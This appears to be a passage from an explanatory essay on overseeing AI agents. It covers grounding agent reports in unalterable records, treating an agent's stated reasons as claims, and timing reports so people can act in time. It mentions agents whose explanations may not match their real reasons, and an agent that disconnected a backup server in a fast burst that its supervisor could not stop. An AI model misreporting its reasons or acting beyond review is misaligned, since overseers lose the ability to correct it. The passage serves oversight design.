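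*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) argues that researchers need to know what is in an agent's summary before they study what people do with it. A company can base its reports on records that the agent can't change, such as the commands it ran and the files that changed. The reports can still include the agent's own explanation, labeled as the reason the agent gave, which is a safer claim than presenting it as the actual reason.

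### Reports that arrive too late

For a report to restore control over an event, someone has to read it and act on it within what remains of the response window:

$$t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < W_{\text{left}}$$

At 15:00, the survey operator has about 20 minutes left. Reading the report takes three minutes, which leaves him about 17 to decide and press the button. If the software had written the report when the fins left their normal range at 14:28, he would have had about 52 minutes instead of 20. A report that appears when something changes is therefore safer than one that appears only at the end of a shift.

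A driver with seven seconds to avoid a collision could read about 28 words in that time, but only if she did nothing else. She needs an alarm and a clear view of the road, and a report can wait until afterwards. Supervising a group of AI agents poses a similar problem if the agents keep working while the supervisor reads, as Relic's testers found.

The analyst gets her 40-second account after the 4-second burst ends, so she can't use it to stop any of the eight actions. She can reconnect the backup server before that night's backup. She can also change her rule so that the software needs her approval before it disconnects a server again.
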